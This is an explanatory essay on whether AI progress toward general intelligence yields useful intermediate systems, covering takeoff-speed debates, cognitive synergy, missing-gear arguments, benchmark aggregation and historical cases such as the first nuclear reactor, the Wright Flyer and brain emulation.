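# Whether progress toward general intelligence yields continuously useful intermediate systems

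## What would it mean for AI to be useful at every stage on the way to general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of an AI system to do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Intermediate systems are the working AI systems that developers build before they reach AGI, whether or not those systems lead to it. Forecasters disagree about how useful intermediate systems will be. Some expect each generation to do more real work than the last, so that AI will have changed the economy considerably by the time AGI arrives. Others compare an intermediate system to a machine missing one small essential part, which does almost nothing until the part is fitted and then does nearly everything. People who agree about when AGI will arrive, or about how dangerous it will be, can still disagree about this.

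Definitions of AGI differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard instead, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system might meet the first definition but not the second if it could do most paid work but failed a memory test that any adult would pass. The choice of definition matters little to the dispute over intermediate systems, provided it stays the same throughout the argument.

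### Ingredients, capability and usefulness

The answer depends much more on what one means by progress. Progress might mean the share of the technical ingredients for general intelligence, such as algorithms, training methods and hardware, that already exist. Nobody can plot that share over time in advance, because nobody has the full list of ingredients. Capability, which is what a system can do when tested, is easier to plot. Usefulness is the value people get from a system in real work, minus its cost and the checking it needs. If an AI system saves a lawyer an hour of drafting but the lawyer spends fifty minutes checking the draft, its usefulness is ten minutes of the lawyer's time, minus the price of the system.

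Any of these curves can be smooth while the next one is not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, argued this in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. One of his examples is AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo's new technical content was small compared with what it shared with earlier AI systems, yet it broke the trend in Go-playing strength, so a small change in ingredients produced a jump in capability.

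His other cases concern the step from capability to usefulness. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second program for predicting protein shapes, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them, but the first AlphaFold was not. He saw the opposite pattern with vaccines. Cutting design time from a day to an hour would bring little benefit, he thought, because most of the remaining delay came from bureaucracy. These cases show that the curves don't always rise together, but not how often they diverge, which a forecaster needs to know.

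The way researchers combine scores for different abilities can prejudge whether intermediate systems count as useful. Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten components, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a tenth of the total score. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scored 27% and its GPT-5 of 2025 scored 57%, although both scored zero on one component, the long-term storage of new memories. A system with full marks on nine components and zero on the tenth would score 90% under an ordinary average, but zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Choosing either formula means assuming in advance whether strengths can make up for gaps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the ordinary average for assuming that they can, and cites findings that extreme imbalance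 between a person's faculties is associated with impairment rather than high general intelligence.

Neither formula measures what an employer would pay for the system with nine parts out of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation or of AI's spread through the economy. The same caution applies to benchmarks, the tests researchers more commonly use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for combining results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model, but that score leaves out speed and price, which matter a great deal to a buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of benchmark results alone to reliably predict usefulness in the real world.

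Experts seem to expect a long delay between machines being able to do all human work and people using them to do it. Sarma and colleagues, who treat capability, deployment and societal transformation as separate stages, cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. The wording of the questions explains some of this 69-year gap, but Sarma and colleagues estimate that different framings of the same definition shift forecasts by only ten to fifteen years.

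### The boat and the island

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the research group AI Impacts gives an example of gradual progress leading to an abrupt change. Boats may improve continuously, but there may still be a threshold at which they can reach the next island.

Suppose a village builds boats whose range, the distance they can go from shore and still come back, starts at 10 km and grows by 20% a year. The nearest island is 17 km away. Fishing earns the village one unit of value per kilometre of range, and trade with the island, once possible, earns 100 units a year.

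| Year | Range (km) | Fishing | Island trade | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 0 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 100 | 117.3 |

A boatbuilder would see nothing odd about year three, since range rose by the usual 20%. But a merchant would say that boats had been worthless until that year, when they became the most valuable thing in the village. The 17 km mark is a payoff threshold, a level of capability at which a small improvement makes usefulness rise sharply.

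The earlier boats were useful to the fishermen at every stage. Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether its valuable uses are mostly like fishing or mostly like the island trade. The locations of the islands also matter, because if dozens of small ones were scattered between 10 and 30 km from shore, even the merchant's income would rise in modest steps, and its overall growth would look nearly smooth.

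According to the missing-gear argument, an AI system that lacks one small essential part has almost no capability, and so is almost useless, until that part is added. Such a system would be like a boat missing two planks below the waterline, which has nearly all its parts but can't sail anywhere.

### How large is a jump?

Progress is continuous when improvement stays close to what past progress would have predicted. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures discontinuities in years of progress at that rate and gives an example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts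 anything above ten years as moderate or substantial and anything above a hundred as large. It also cites a real and much smaller case in computer chess, where an advance in 2007 was worth a bit over five years of earlier progress.

In the village boat example, the size of the discontinuity depends on the metric. Range has no discontinuity in year three. Total value had also been growing by 20% a year, but it then rose from 14.4 to 117.3, which would have taken about eleven and a half years at that rate. Since the rise took one year, the discontinuity is about ten and a half years, just over the threshold. The calculation doesn't work for island trade alone, because any rise from zero counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts treats such first appearances as a separate phenomenon because every new product has one.

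The measure also depends on judgement, because somebody has to decide whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and when it began, and a noisy record can support several answers. Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress in an afternoon scores zero.

Under this definition, continuous progress can be fast. If a quantity has been growing tenfold every year and does so for another five, it will multiply by 100,000 over those five years without a discontinuity. Someone who believes progress will be continuous can therefore still expect the world to become unrecognisable within a few years, leaving people very little time to adapt.

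### Christiano's doubling test

Debates about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest to very large effects on the world, for years lacked anything to measure. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

Christiano's takeoff is "slow" only relative to the even faster growth that would follow it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute, world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years, as in Christiano's scenario, would require about 19% a year, which has no precedent in modern times.

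The past mostly fits his pattern. AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to history, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only candidates were between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. Even the industrial revolution counts as gradual by this standard. Yudkowsky does not expect the pattern to hold. In the 2021 exchange, he predicted ordinary growth, with no four-year doubling, until AI brought it to a sudden and catastrophic end. The two men therefore disagree about whether there will be years of extraordinary growth before the most powerful systems exist, which anyone could observe.

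If AI caused output to double in four years, that would show the systems responsible were useful, but a failure to double would be much weaker evidence that they were useless. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains that AI may develop gradually yet remain too small a part of the economy to move the total until very late. Suppose the part of the economy that runs on AI grows tenfold every year, from 0.05 units to 0.5, 5, 50 and 500, while the rest stays at 100. Total output then goes from roughly 100 to 100.5, 105, 150 and 600. Takeoff counts as fast because output doubles within the final year, without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. Yet the AI part grew at the same rate throughout, and people got ten times as much from it each year.

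### The debate and its stakes

The modern argument began in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how suddenly powerful AI would appear. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that they met again for a live debate in June 2011. In that debate, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky argued that some AI system would make a fast and local leap in capability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson doubted that one project could outpace the combined efforts of everyone else improving software. Yudkowsky's case rested mostly on AI systems that improve themselves. But in *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) added that the distance between chimpanzees and humans hints that a machine might become far more powerful when it gets its last gear, though he called this only a light suggestion. The missing-gear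 argument takes its name from this passage.

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, reached a similar view from an engineering perspective, proposing that two-thirds of an AGI system may not be much use. In 2018, Christiano argued for the opposing view that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that this version will matter almost as much. The same year, AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, reviewed the arguments for a large discontinuity near AGI and found none of them convincing, but left the question open. The threshold view still has supporters despite the smooth trends of recent years. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* accepts that the length of task AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, but argues that a quantity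 can rise smoothly and still have drastic results.

Whether AI is useful at every stage affects how much warning people get. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy as they observe labour-market effects. That is sensible if intermediate systems displace some workers before later ones displace many, but it is poor advice if the first visible effect is also the largest. Usefulness also affects what developers and regulators can learn, since they can discover how AI systems go wrong from weaker ones only if those are good enough for people to put to work.

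AI Impacts holds that one developer arguably needs some large discontinuity to gain a decisive advantage. The village example shows why a threshold matters so much in a race. Suppose a rival village builds equally good boats one year later. If boats are useful only for fishing, the leader's catch is 20% larger. But in year three the leader has all of the island trade, because its boats can travel 17.3 km and reach the island, while the rival's can travel only 14.4 km.

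## Why might a partly built general intelligence be of little use?

In 2011 Goertzel and Wigmore were working on OpenCog, a software design that combines several memory systems, each with its own learning process. They could not find a good way to measure their progress. It was easy to think of tests for a finished general intelligence, such as having a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree on the same terms as the human students, but much harder to think of tests for a partly built one. One candidate requires a robot to enter an ordinary American house, find the coffee machine and make coffee. Another requires a program to read a story and answer questions about it. Some researchers thought that only a system well on its way to general intelligence could pass such tests. Others expected that somebody would eventually pass each test with a program written specifically for it and of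 little use for anything else.

Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the trouble lay in general intelligence itself. They proposed that a system missing some of its parts might perform badly at everything, however good the remaining parts were.

### Cognitive synergy

They call a property of a whole system "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built. For example, a computer program's ability to run is tricky because deleting one bracket can destroy it, but the program's length is not, because the same deletion shortens it by only one character. They suppose that general intelligence is tricky too, at least for a system with limited computing power.

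One proposed reason is cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that general intelligence depends on several components working together, so a system with only some of them performs poorly. For example, a system that needs ten components might have human-level intelligence with all ten, be badly impaired with eight, and be able to do hardly anything with six or seven. The example doesn't assume any particular list of ten. A different design might need only seven components, but it would be crippled with five.

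In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2018) later defined synergy as a relationship between processes that help each other when they get stuck. Suppose a reasoning process is looking for a proof twenty steps long and has ten options at each step, which makes a hundred billion billion possible sequences. If a memory process can recall similar problems and rule out all but two options at each step, only about a million sequences remain. Without that help, the reasoning process would fail to find the proof, even though nothing inside it is broken. For a three-step proof, the same help reduces 1,000 sequences to eight, but a computer can search either number in an instant. So even if synergy is strong, an incomplete system could solve easy problems, and its usefulness would depend on how many valuable problems are easy.

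A badly impaired system might still beat everything else available, so synergy alone doesn't explain why tests of partial progress are so hard to design. Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger hypothesis called tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, there is a program much simpler than any six of the ten components that does the task much better than those six working together. A component that has to cooperate with nine others may be harder to build than one that works alone, and may have to be more complicated. They had found this in OpenCog, where closely integrating a process with others usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

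If they are right, on any test some narrow program will beat an incomplete general system. They conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since a design can be on the right path without them.

A partly built general system can be useful even if a purpose-built program would beat it at every task. Suppose a company has 1,000 small clerical tasks. Fully automating each one would be worth $20,000, but writing a narrow program for it would cost $50,000, so nobody will write the programs. An incomplete general system that captured half the value of each task would be worth $10 million to the company.

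Test results since 2011 also count against the stronger hypothesis. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, including comprehension, and for mathematics, even though it scored zero for long-term memory storage. No narrow program could do much better on the reading, writing and mathematics tests. GPT-5 also got full marks for transcribing speech and partial marks for interpreting images, so a defender of the hypothesis could call it a narrow program for handling text only by using "narrow" very loosely.

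### Missing gears and single insights

The missing-gear argument reaches a similar conclusion by considering the absence of one small part. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that removing a few simple gears, 2% of a machine's mass, can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His example was feral children, who have human brains but grow up without human company and so lack the culture that other children absorb. He thought this culture might be an important gear even if it is a shallow part of the machinery. Such a part need not be hard to find. Yudkowsky has also imagined an AI project turning a seven-day lead into an unbeatable one, which would be odd if the last step always required a great discovery.

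Under cognitive synergy, usefulness does not depend on any single component. A developer who has built six of ten components should see some improvement by the time there are eight. If one missing component were essential, the developer would see almost no improvement until it was added.

Both arguments differ from the idea that general intelligence rests on one great undiscovered insight, which AI Impacts discusses under the name "one algorithm". If intelligence is conceptually simple, finding that insight could bring an enormous advance. AI Impacts considers this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things before and large discontinuities have still been rare. Even if it were true, we could infer little from it about how useful earlier systems would be. A chess program built without the insight may be very good at chess, even though it isn't an unfinished general intelligence.

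*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model disagreements about AI risk, distinguishes whether there is a "missing gear", a last step that makes an otherwise complete system work, from how many breakthroughs remain. If only one or two remain, the last could be a large share of the whole problem, but the last of a hundred would probably be a small improvement on a system that is already almost as useful. The paper gives whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, as the likely example of a missing gear. A project 99% of the way there would presumably have nothing like 99% of the finished emulation's ability. Current machine learning might behave quite differently, so how useful a partly built system is may depend on which kind of system reaches general intelligence.

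*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that with most technologies, developers can get fairly good results without some of the component inventions. Progress then looks smooth even if each component goes abruptly from not working to working. The paper gives nuclear weapons and aircraft as exceptions. AI Impacts mentions the idea that half of a word processor is not a useful precursor to a word processor. That is true if a programmer deletes every second line of the code, because the program won't start, but people can still write letters with a word processor that lacks tables, footnotes and spell-checking.

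### Three ways to combine ten parts

The usefulness of a partly built system depends on how the quality of its components combines into overall performance. Suppose a system has ten components, each with a quality between 0 and 100%. Its overall performance might be the average of the ten if each task uses only one component. It might be the product if a task succeeds only when all ten components independently do their part. Or it might equal the quality of the weakest component, as the output of a production line equals that of its slowest machine.

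| System | Average | Product | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight perfect parts, two absent | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Ten parts at 90% quality | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Ten parts at 50% quality | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

A system missing two parts is worthless under two of the three rules, while one with ten parts at 90% has some value under all three. The argument that intermediate systems would be useless therefore depends on whether early systems lack some parts entirely or have crude versions of all of them.

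Crude parts can also be nearly worthless together, if they are crude enough and the product rule holds. But a developer who measured performance would then see it improve well before the parts were finished. As the quality of all ten parts rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, performance rises steeply, from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines actual scores under several rules. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, and it would be zero if the paper didn't replace the zero score for memory storage with a tiny positive number. The paper also describes a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise to about 55%. If the geometric mean measured usefulness, GPT-5 would have been of very little use because it lacked memory storage. The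 paper calls still stricter rules "excessively punitive" because they reduce uneven but meaningful progress to almost nothing.

None of these rules seems right for a system that does many different jobs. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also divide general intelligence into ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They expect a system with a significant weakness in one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, though it would still be able to do others.

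Suppose every task needs three of the ten components and every combination of three is equally common. A system with nine components can do 70% of the tasks. With eight it can do 47%, with seven 29% and with six 17%. These figures are close to Goertzel and Wigmore's illustration, in which a system with eight components is badly impaired and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. But this model has no threshold, and a system with only six components can still do some tasks. Each new component adds more tasks than the one before. If each task needed more components, the share of tasks a system could do would rise more steeply as the last components were added, and a task that needed all ten would be impossible until the system was complete.

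### Two thirds of a brain

Goertzel and Wigmore support their conclusion with a comparison, suggesting that two thirds of a human brain may not be much use. But even half of a cerebrum is evidently very useful, judging by the results of hemispherectomy. In this operation, surgeons remove or disconnect one of the brain's two cerebral hemispheres, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school. They typically have a weak hand and lose half of their field of vision, and many have learning difficulties, though the disease that led to the operation accounts for some of these.

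The operation makes losing a hemisphere look less harmful than it usually is, because the lost hemisphere often worked badly beforehand and a young brain can move functions such as language to the other side. Adults recover less. A large stroke in the left hemisphere can permanently take away most of an adult's speech, although the person may still recognise family and find the way home.

The American patient Henry Molaison is the closest human parallel to an AI system that cannot store long-term memories. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, and he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. His measured IQ did not fall, and he could hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise describe a system with a 90% overall score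 and no memory storage as impaired by a form of amnesia. Molaison's case supports this comparison, but it also shows that much ability can survive the loss of memory storage.

What a person can do with part of the brain missing depends mostly on which part it is. Damage to a small region of the upper brainstem can leave a person in a permanent coma even when the rest of the brain is intact. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, normally contains most of the brain's neurons, yet a few people born without one have learned to walk and speak, though late and clumsily.

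Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, said in a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's essay that he recognised cognitive synergy from his work with brain-injured people. Planning, for instance, needs several mental processes to work together, so when a patient plans badly, an assessor may be unable to tell which process has failed. This is good evidence that some abilities depend on many parts, but weaker evidence about intelligence as a whole, since a patient who cannot plan may still talk, read and remember.

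Brain damage is also an imperfect model of an unfinished AI system. Molaison's surviving abilities had developed over 27 years alongside a working hippocampus. If an AI system had only six of its ten modules, those six would never have had the other four to learn from, and might do worse. People born without a cerebellum are a better comparison in this respect, because the rest of their brain developed without it.

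### Would the argument excuse a failing project?

The essay's argument is open to suspicion because developers with poor results have an interest in believing that those results mean nothing. If a good design performs badly until it is nearly complete, a funder can't use poor results to distinguish it from a design that will never work.

Suppose the funder gives a design a 5% chance of being on the right path, and thinks that good and bad designs alike have a 95% chance of disappointing at the halfway stage. After a disappointing result, the chance is still 5%. If the argument is sound, the funder has no reason to lower the estimate after such a result, but the argument gives no reason to raise it either.

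Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated the suspicion that they wanted to avoid testing their software, and denied it. They wrote that they would love a rigorous test of intermediate progress, partly to convince sceptics and funders. In the comments, Goertzel described a test that he thought might work. Developers would submit their systems without knowing the tasks, and testers would then give each system many very different ones and watch how well it learned them. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, after which their abilities would jump and then improve steadily.

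A developer could refute that prediction by building an incomplete system that did well. But the prediction doesn't help the funder before the jump, when good and bad designs would still look the same.

Goertzel's denial seems sincere, given his later work. He and his co-authors adopted a pragmatic goal for measuring progress in their roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey of the field, he still found measures of partial progress "controversial and problematic". He did not give up the hypothesis, and in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), an overview of his approach, he still stresses the importance of a shared way of representing knowledge for cognitive synergy.

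Goertzel's formal definition of synergy suggests a better answer to the objection than the essay gave. If synergy means that processes help each other when they get stuck, developers can look for it in an unfinished system. They could give six components a set of problems, count how often each gets stuck, then add a seventh component and count again. If the first six got stuck just as often, the design would lack the property that was supposed to make it work. Goertzel hoped the formal model would help people evaluate how much synergy a design allows. A funder could ask for such results years before the system did anything impressive.

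### Networks that learn as a whole

Developers train large neural networks, including those behind GPT-4 and GPT-5, as a whole, whereas the picture of ten components assumes that engineers build the parts separately and then fit them together. Training adjusts a network's huge number of values together, a little at a time, to reduce its errors. A small or half-trained network tends to have crude versions of many abilities, so it is closer to the system with ten parts at 50% than to the one with two parts missing.

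Training of this kind also relies on partial success, because if an ability reduced no errors until it was complete, nothing would guide the training process towards it. Training therefore favours abilities that are somewhat useful in rough form, though this doesn't guarantee that every ability improves smoothly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many AI abilities correlate highly with the amount of computing that developers put into the main stage of training.

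Their own scores are more uneven. GPT-4 got zero on four of the ten components: on-the-spot reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. It therefore had six, the number at which the system in Goertzel and Wigmore's illustration can hardly do anything, yet it could write essays, explain scientific ideas and produce working computer code. The comparison is loose because these components are categories of test, while OpenCog's are mechanisms inside a program. GPT-5 scored 70%, 40% and 60% on three of the four components where GPT-4 got zero.

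Goertzel and Wigmore allowed for systems without distinct parts, and thought the same sensitivity could appear in quantities that vary continuously. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, worried that slightly better behaviour might require a very large change in the underlying mechanism, perhaps one that nobody could find. The success of neural networks suggests that this happens less often than he feared, at least when a machine searches for the change and can adjust the whole mechanism at once.

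Modules have since come back in a different form. Developers now give networks search tools, external memory and the ability to call other AI systems, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to become increasingly impractical to test the core model apart from these additions. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of how AI systems can keep learning after their initial training, describes capability as residing in external memory and stored skills as well as in the network itself. Continual learning is one candidate for an essential missing part, but developers already have partial substitutes, such as loading an entire codebase into a model's working memory because the model can't learn it permanently. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues criticized this as inefficient and expensive, and judged that it would not scale to tasks with weeks of accumulated context. For shorter tasks,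 however, programmers could use the model before anyone solved the memory problem.

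## Which inventions did nothing until they were nearly complete?

Some machines did almost nothing until they were nearly finished. One was the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built at the University of Chicago in 1942.

### The first reactor

The reactor was a pile of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium inside. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei, some escape from the pile, and other atoms absorb the rest. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for every neutron in the generation before.

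Suppose k is 0.9 and a single neutron starts a chain. On average it has 0.9 successors in the next generation, then 0.81, then 0.729, until the chain dies out. The average total number of neutrons is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − k), or 10.

| k | Neutrons in the whole chain, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| Above 1 | No fixed limit |

In a nuclear chain reaction, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Raising k from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by less than 1% but makes the chain ten times as long. When k is above 1, the number of neutrons keeps growing until something stops it, such as a control rod. The Chicago pile reached a k of about 1.0006, at which one neutron has about 400 descendants in the ten-thousandth generation. At 0.9994, the whole chain started by one neutron would total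 fewer than 1,700 neutrons.

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky used the first critical nuclear pile as an example against Christiano's view that a slightly weaker version of any powerful AI will come first. He thought such statements were often true, but not in the way people picture them. An almost critical pile did come before the first critical one, but only by an hour. People had also experimented with other nuclear systems, but got little net power from them.

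Fermi's pile had a real threshold, but he could predict which layer would make it critical. The neutron count rose as his team added layers, and he plotted its inverse, which falls towards zero as k, the neutron multiplication factor, approaches 1. Measuring only the power output would not have given this warning.

A reactor with k below 1 could be useful if something else supplied the neutrons. In the 1990s the physicist Carlo Rubbia proposed a power station with a k of about 0.98, in which a particle accelerator would steadily supply neutrons and each would start a chain of about fifty. But this design needs an expensive accelerator to keep the reaction going, while a critical reactor sustains it by itself.

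The Chicago pile was still not a useful source of energy after it crossed the threshold, producing only about half a watt on its first day. Nine years passed before a reactor in Idaho generated electricity, at first only enough for four light bulbs. Reactors were useful to the military sooner, and by the end of 1944 much larger ones were making plutonium for bombs.

### The Wright brothers

Yudkowsky's other example was the Wright Flyer, the powered aeroplane that Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew in December 1903. He said the brothers had built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. That is true of any aeroplane, because lift rises with the square of airspeed. At a fifth of the speed, the same wings produce only a twenty-fifth of the lift, which is too little to get the machine off the ground.

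The Wright brothers' prototypes did fly. The brothers tested gliders on the coast of North Carolina in 1900, 1901 and 1902. The 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so that autumn they built a small wind tunnel in Dayton, Ohio, and tested about 200 model wings. They used the results to design the 1902 glider, which flew much better, and then added an engine and propellers.

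| Year | Machine | Longest flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1902 | Third glider | 26 seconds |
| 1903 | First powered aeroplane | 59 seconds |
| 1904 | Second powered aeroplane | 5 minutes |
| 1905 | Third powered aeroplane | 39 minutes |

Flight duration improved in a series of very large steps, but aeroplanes took longer to become useful. A 59-second flight was too short for passenger travel, and the US Army did not buy a Wright aeroplane until 1909.

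Other inventors had built machines that partly worked. In the 1890s Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in Germany, the longest around 250 metres. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for about a kilometre in 1896, but his full-size version fell into the Potomac River twice in 1903. Anyone who only needed to leave the ground could use a balloon, as the French did to carry mail out of Paris during the siege of 1870.

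In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere counts heavier-than-air flight as a discontinuity because he judges that the Wright brothers made unusually rapid progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found only one jump of more than ten years of progress in airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, when the British Fairey Delta 2 broke the record in 1956. That series begins with the Wright Flyer, so it can't show whether the Flyer itself was a jump.

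AI Impacts suggests that if the first version of a technology matters a great deal, some older and broader measure should also jump. The Flyer caused no such jump in travel. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, slower than many trains of the time, and it could not take anyone from one town to the next.

### Unfinished copies and earlier designs

A bridge that stops in the middle of a river carries no traffic, but people have been crossing rivers on finished bridges for thousands of years. The earlier ones were shorter, narrower or weaker. Technologies usually develop this way, through a series of finished but weaker designs rather than the gradual completion of a single design.

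The comparison with AI is misleading if it treats an earlier model as an unfinished version of a later one. A company may be unable to sell a half-built model, but its customers can still use the previous one. GPT-4 was a fully trained model rather than a partial GPT-5. OpenAI released it and charged for it, and people could decide whether its answers were worth the price.

Word processors were also useful long before they were complete. In 1964 IBM began selling an electric typewriter that recorded text on magnetic tape, so a typist could correct a mistake and have the machine retype the page. It had no screen and far fewer functions than a modern word processor, but it saved typists a lot of work. Later products added a screen, then spell-checking and a choice of typefaces. A programmer might have worked on one of these products for months before it ran, but buyers could use the earlier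 products in the meantime.

An unfinished copy of an invention can be useful, depending on which part is missing. The George Washington Bridge between New York and New Jersey opened in 1931 with six lanes. Engineers added two more in 1946 and a lower deck with another six in 1962. For its first 15 years the bridge had fewer than half of its eventual lanes, but it still carried traffic because each lane reached both banks.

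Goertzel and Wigmore's argument is strongest for a project like their own. OpenCog's developers had a particular design in mind, and if it needed ten components, a version with six was unfinished. But a funder comparing projects, or a forecaster asking how useful AI will be, also has to consider simpler designs that other people could finish first.

The reactor is still an example under this distinction, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. The last pile before criticality was not a weaker self-sustaining reactor, and no earlier design could have been one. The Wright brothers' case is only partly an example. Their gliders and early aeroplanes were finished machines that flew, but they had to improve a great deal before anyone would pay for them. A self-driving car that still needs a person at the wheel raises a similar difficulty.

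### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is the best candidate for an invention that would do nothing until it was nearly complete, because engineers would be copying an existing design from detailed scans of a person's brain. If they didn't understand how the brain worked, they could not easily design a simpler one that did half as much. They would have to keep improving the copy until it behaved like a person.

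In a 2008 post in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson expected a project to aim first for a brain emulation accurate enough to talk to, and then to make it cheaper. An emulation that cost more to run than any human wage, after adjusting for its speed, would have little direct value. But exclusive rights to make one that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

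An emulation would therefore have to pass two thresholds, one for accuracy and one for cost. Hanson, who usually argues for gradual change, accepted that the first would be sharp. He answered "Exactly" when Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, described "this very sharp threshold in how well the resulting emulation runs" as the technology improves.

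The cost threshold might be less abrupt. Suppose an emulated lawyer costs $100 million a year to run at first, the cost falls tenfold every year, and most human lawyers earn $200,000.

| Year | Yearly cost of one emulation | Who might hire it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | Almost nobody |
| 1 | $10 million | Almost nobody |
| 2 | $1 million | Employers of a few very highly paid lawyers |
| 3 | $100,000 | Most law firms |

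Cost falls smoothly, but nearly all the usefulness comes between years two and three. Wages differ between professions, which would spread the change out. Hanson also thought it might take months or years for regulators to approve emulations and for employers to reorganise work around them.

Carl Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives a reason for expecting a more sudden change. Once emulated engineers cost less than human ones, a project could use them to improve emulation itself. It could expand by adding computers instead of hiring people, and so grow from thousands of human workers to millions of emulated engineers.

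In Shulman's model, the project accumulates research at a rate equal to its amount of hardware multiplied by the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Suppose that number doubles whenever the accumulated research doubles. If the accumulated research would otherwise double once a year, ten times as much hardware would make it double about every five weeks. If each doubling of research increased the number of researchers per unit of hardware by much less, progress would slow down instead.

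Hanson disputed that the leading project would widen its lead. He argued that being good at making emulations does not necessarily make a company good at making cheaper ones, and that anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman replied that the first project to reach a cost-effective design would get a much higher return on its research spending than its competitors, because it alone could buy research at the lower price.

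Both were writing about what happens after an emulation works, and neither said outright that a partial emulation would be worthless. Some intermediate results would probably have value. For example, better brain scans might help doctors, and a model of one brain region might help neuroscientists test drugs. An accurate emulation of a fly would be complete but less capable, and it couldn't draft a contract. Emulations might therefore be able to do almost no paid work for decades while the technology improved.

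This is good evidence that a path to general intelligence could have nearly useless intermediate systems. It matters less for current AI, whose developers aren't trying to copy a particular brain. They can choose any design that works, including one that does only part of what a person does.

### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies have made sudden progress of any kind. Its researchers looked for possible cases and asked others for suggestions, offering a bounty in 2015. For each case they chose one or more measures, based partly on what data they could find. By 2020 they had examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

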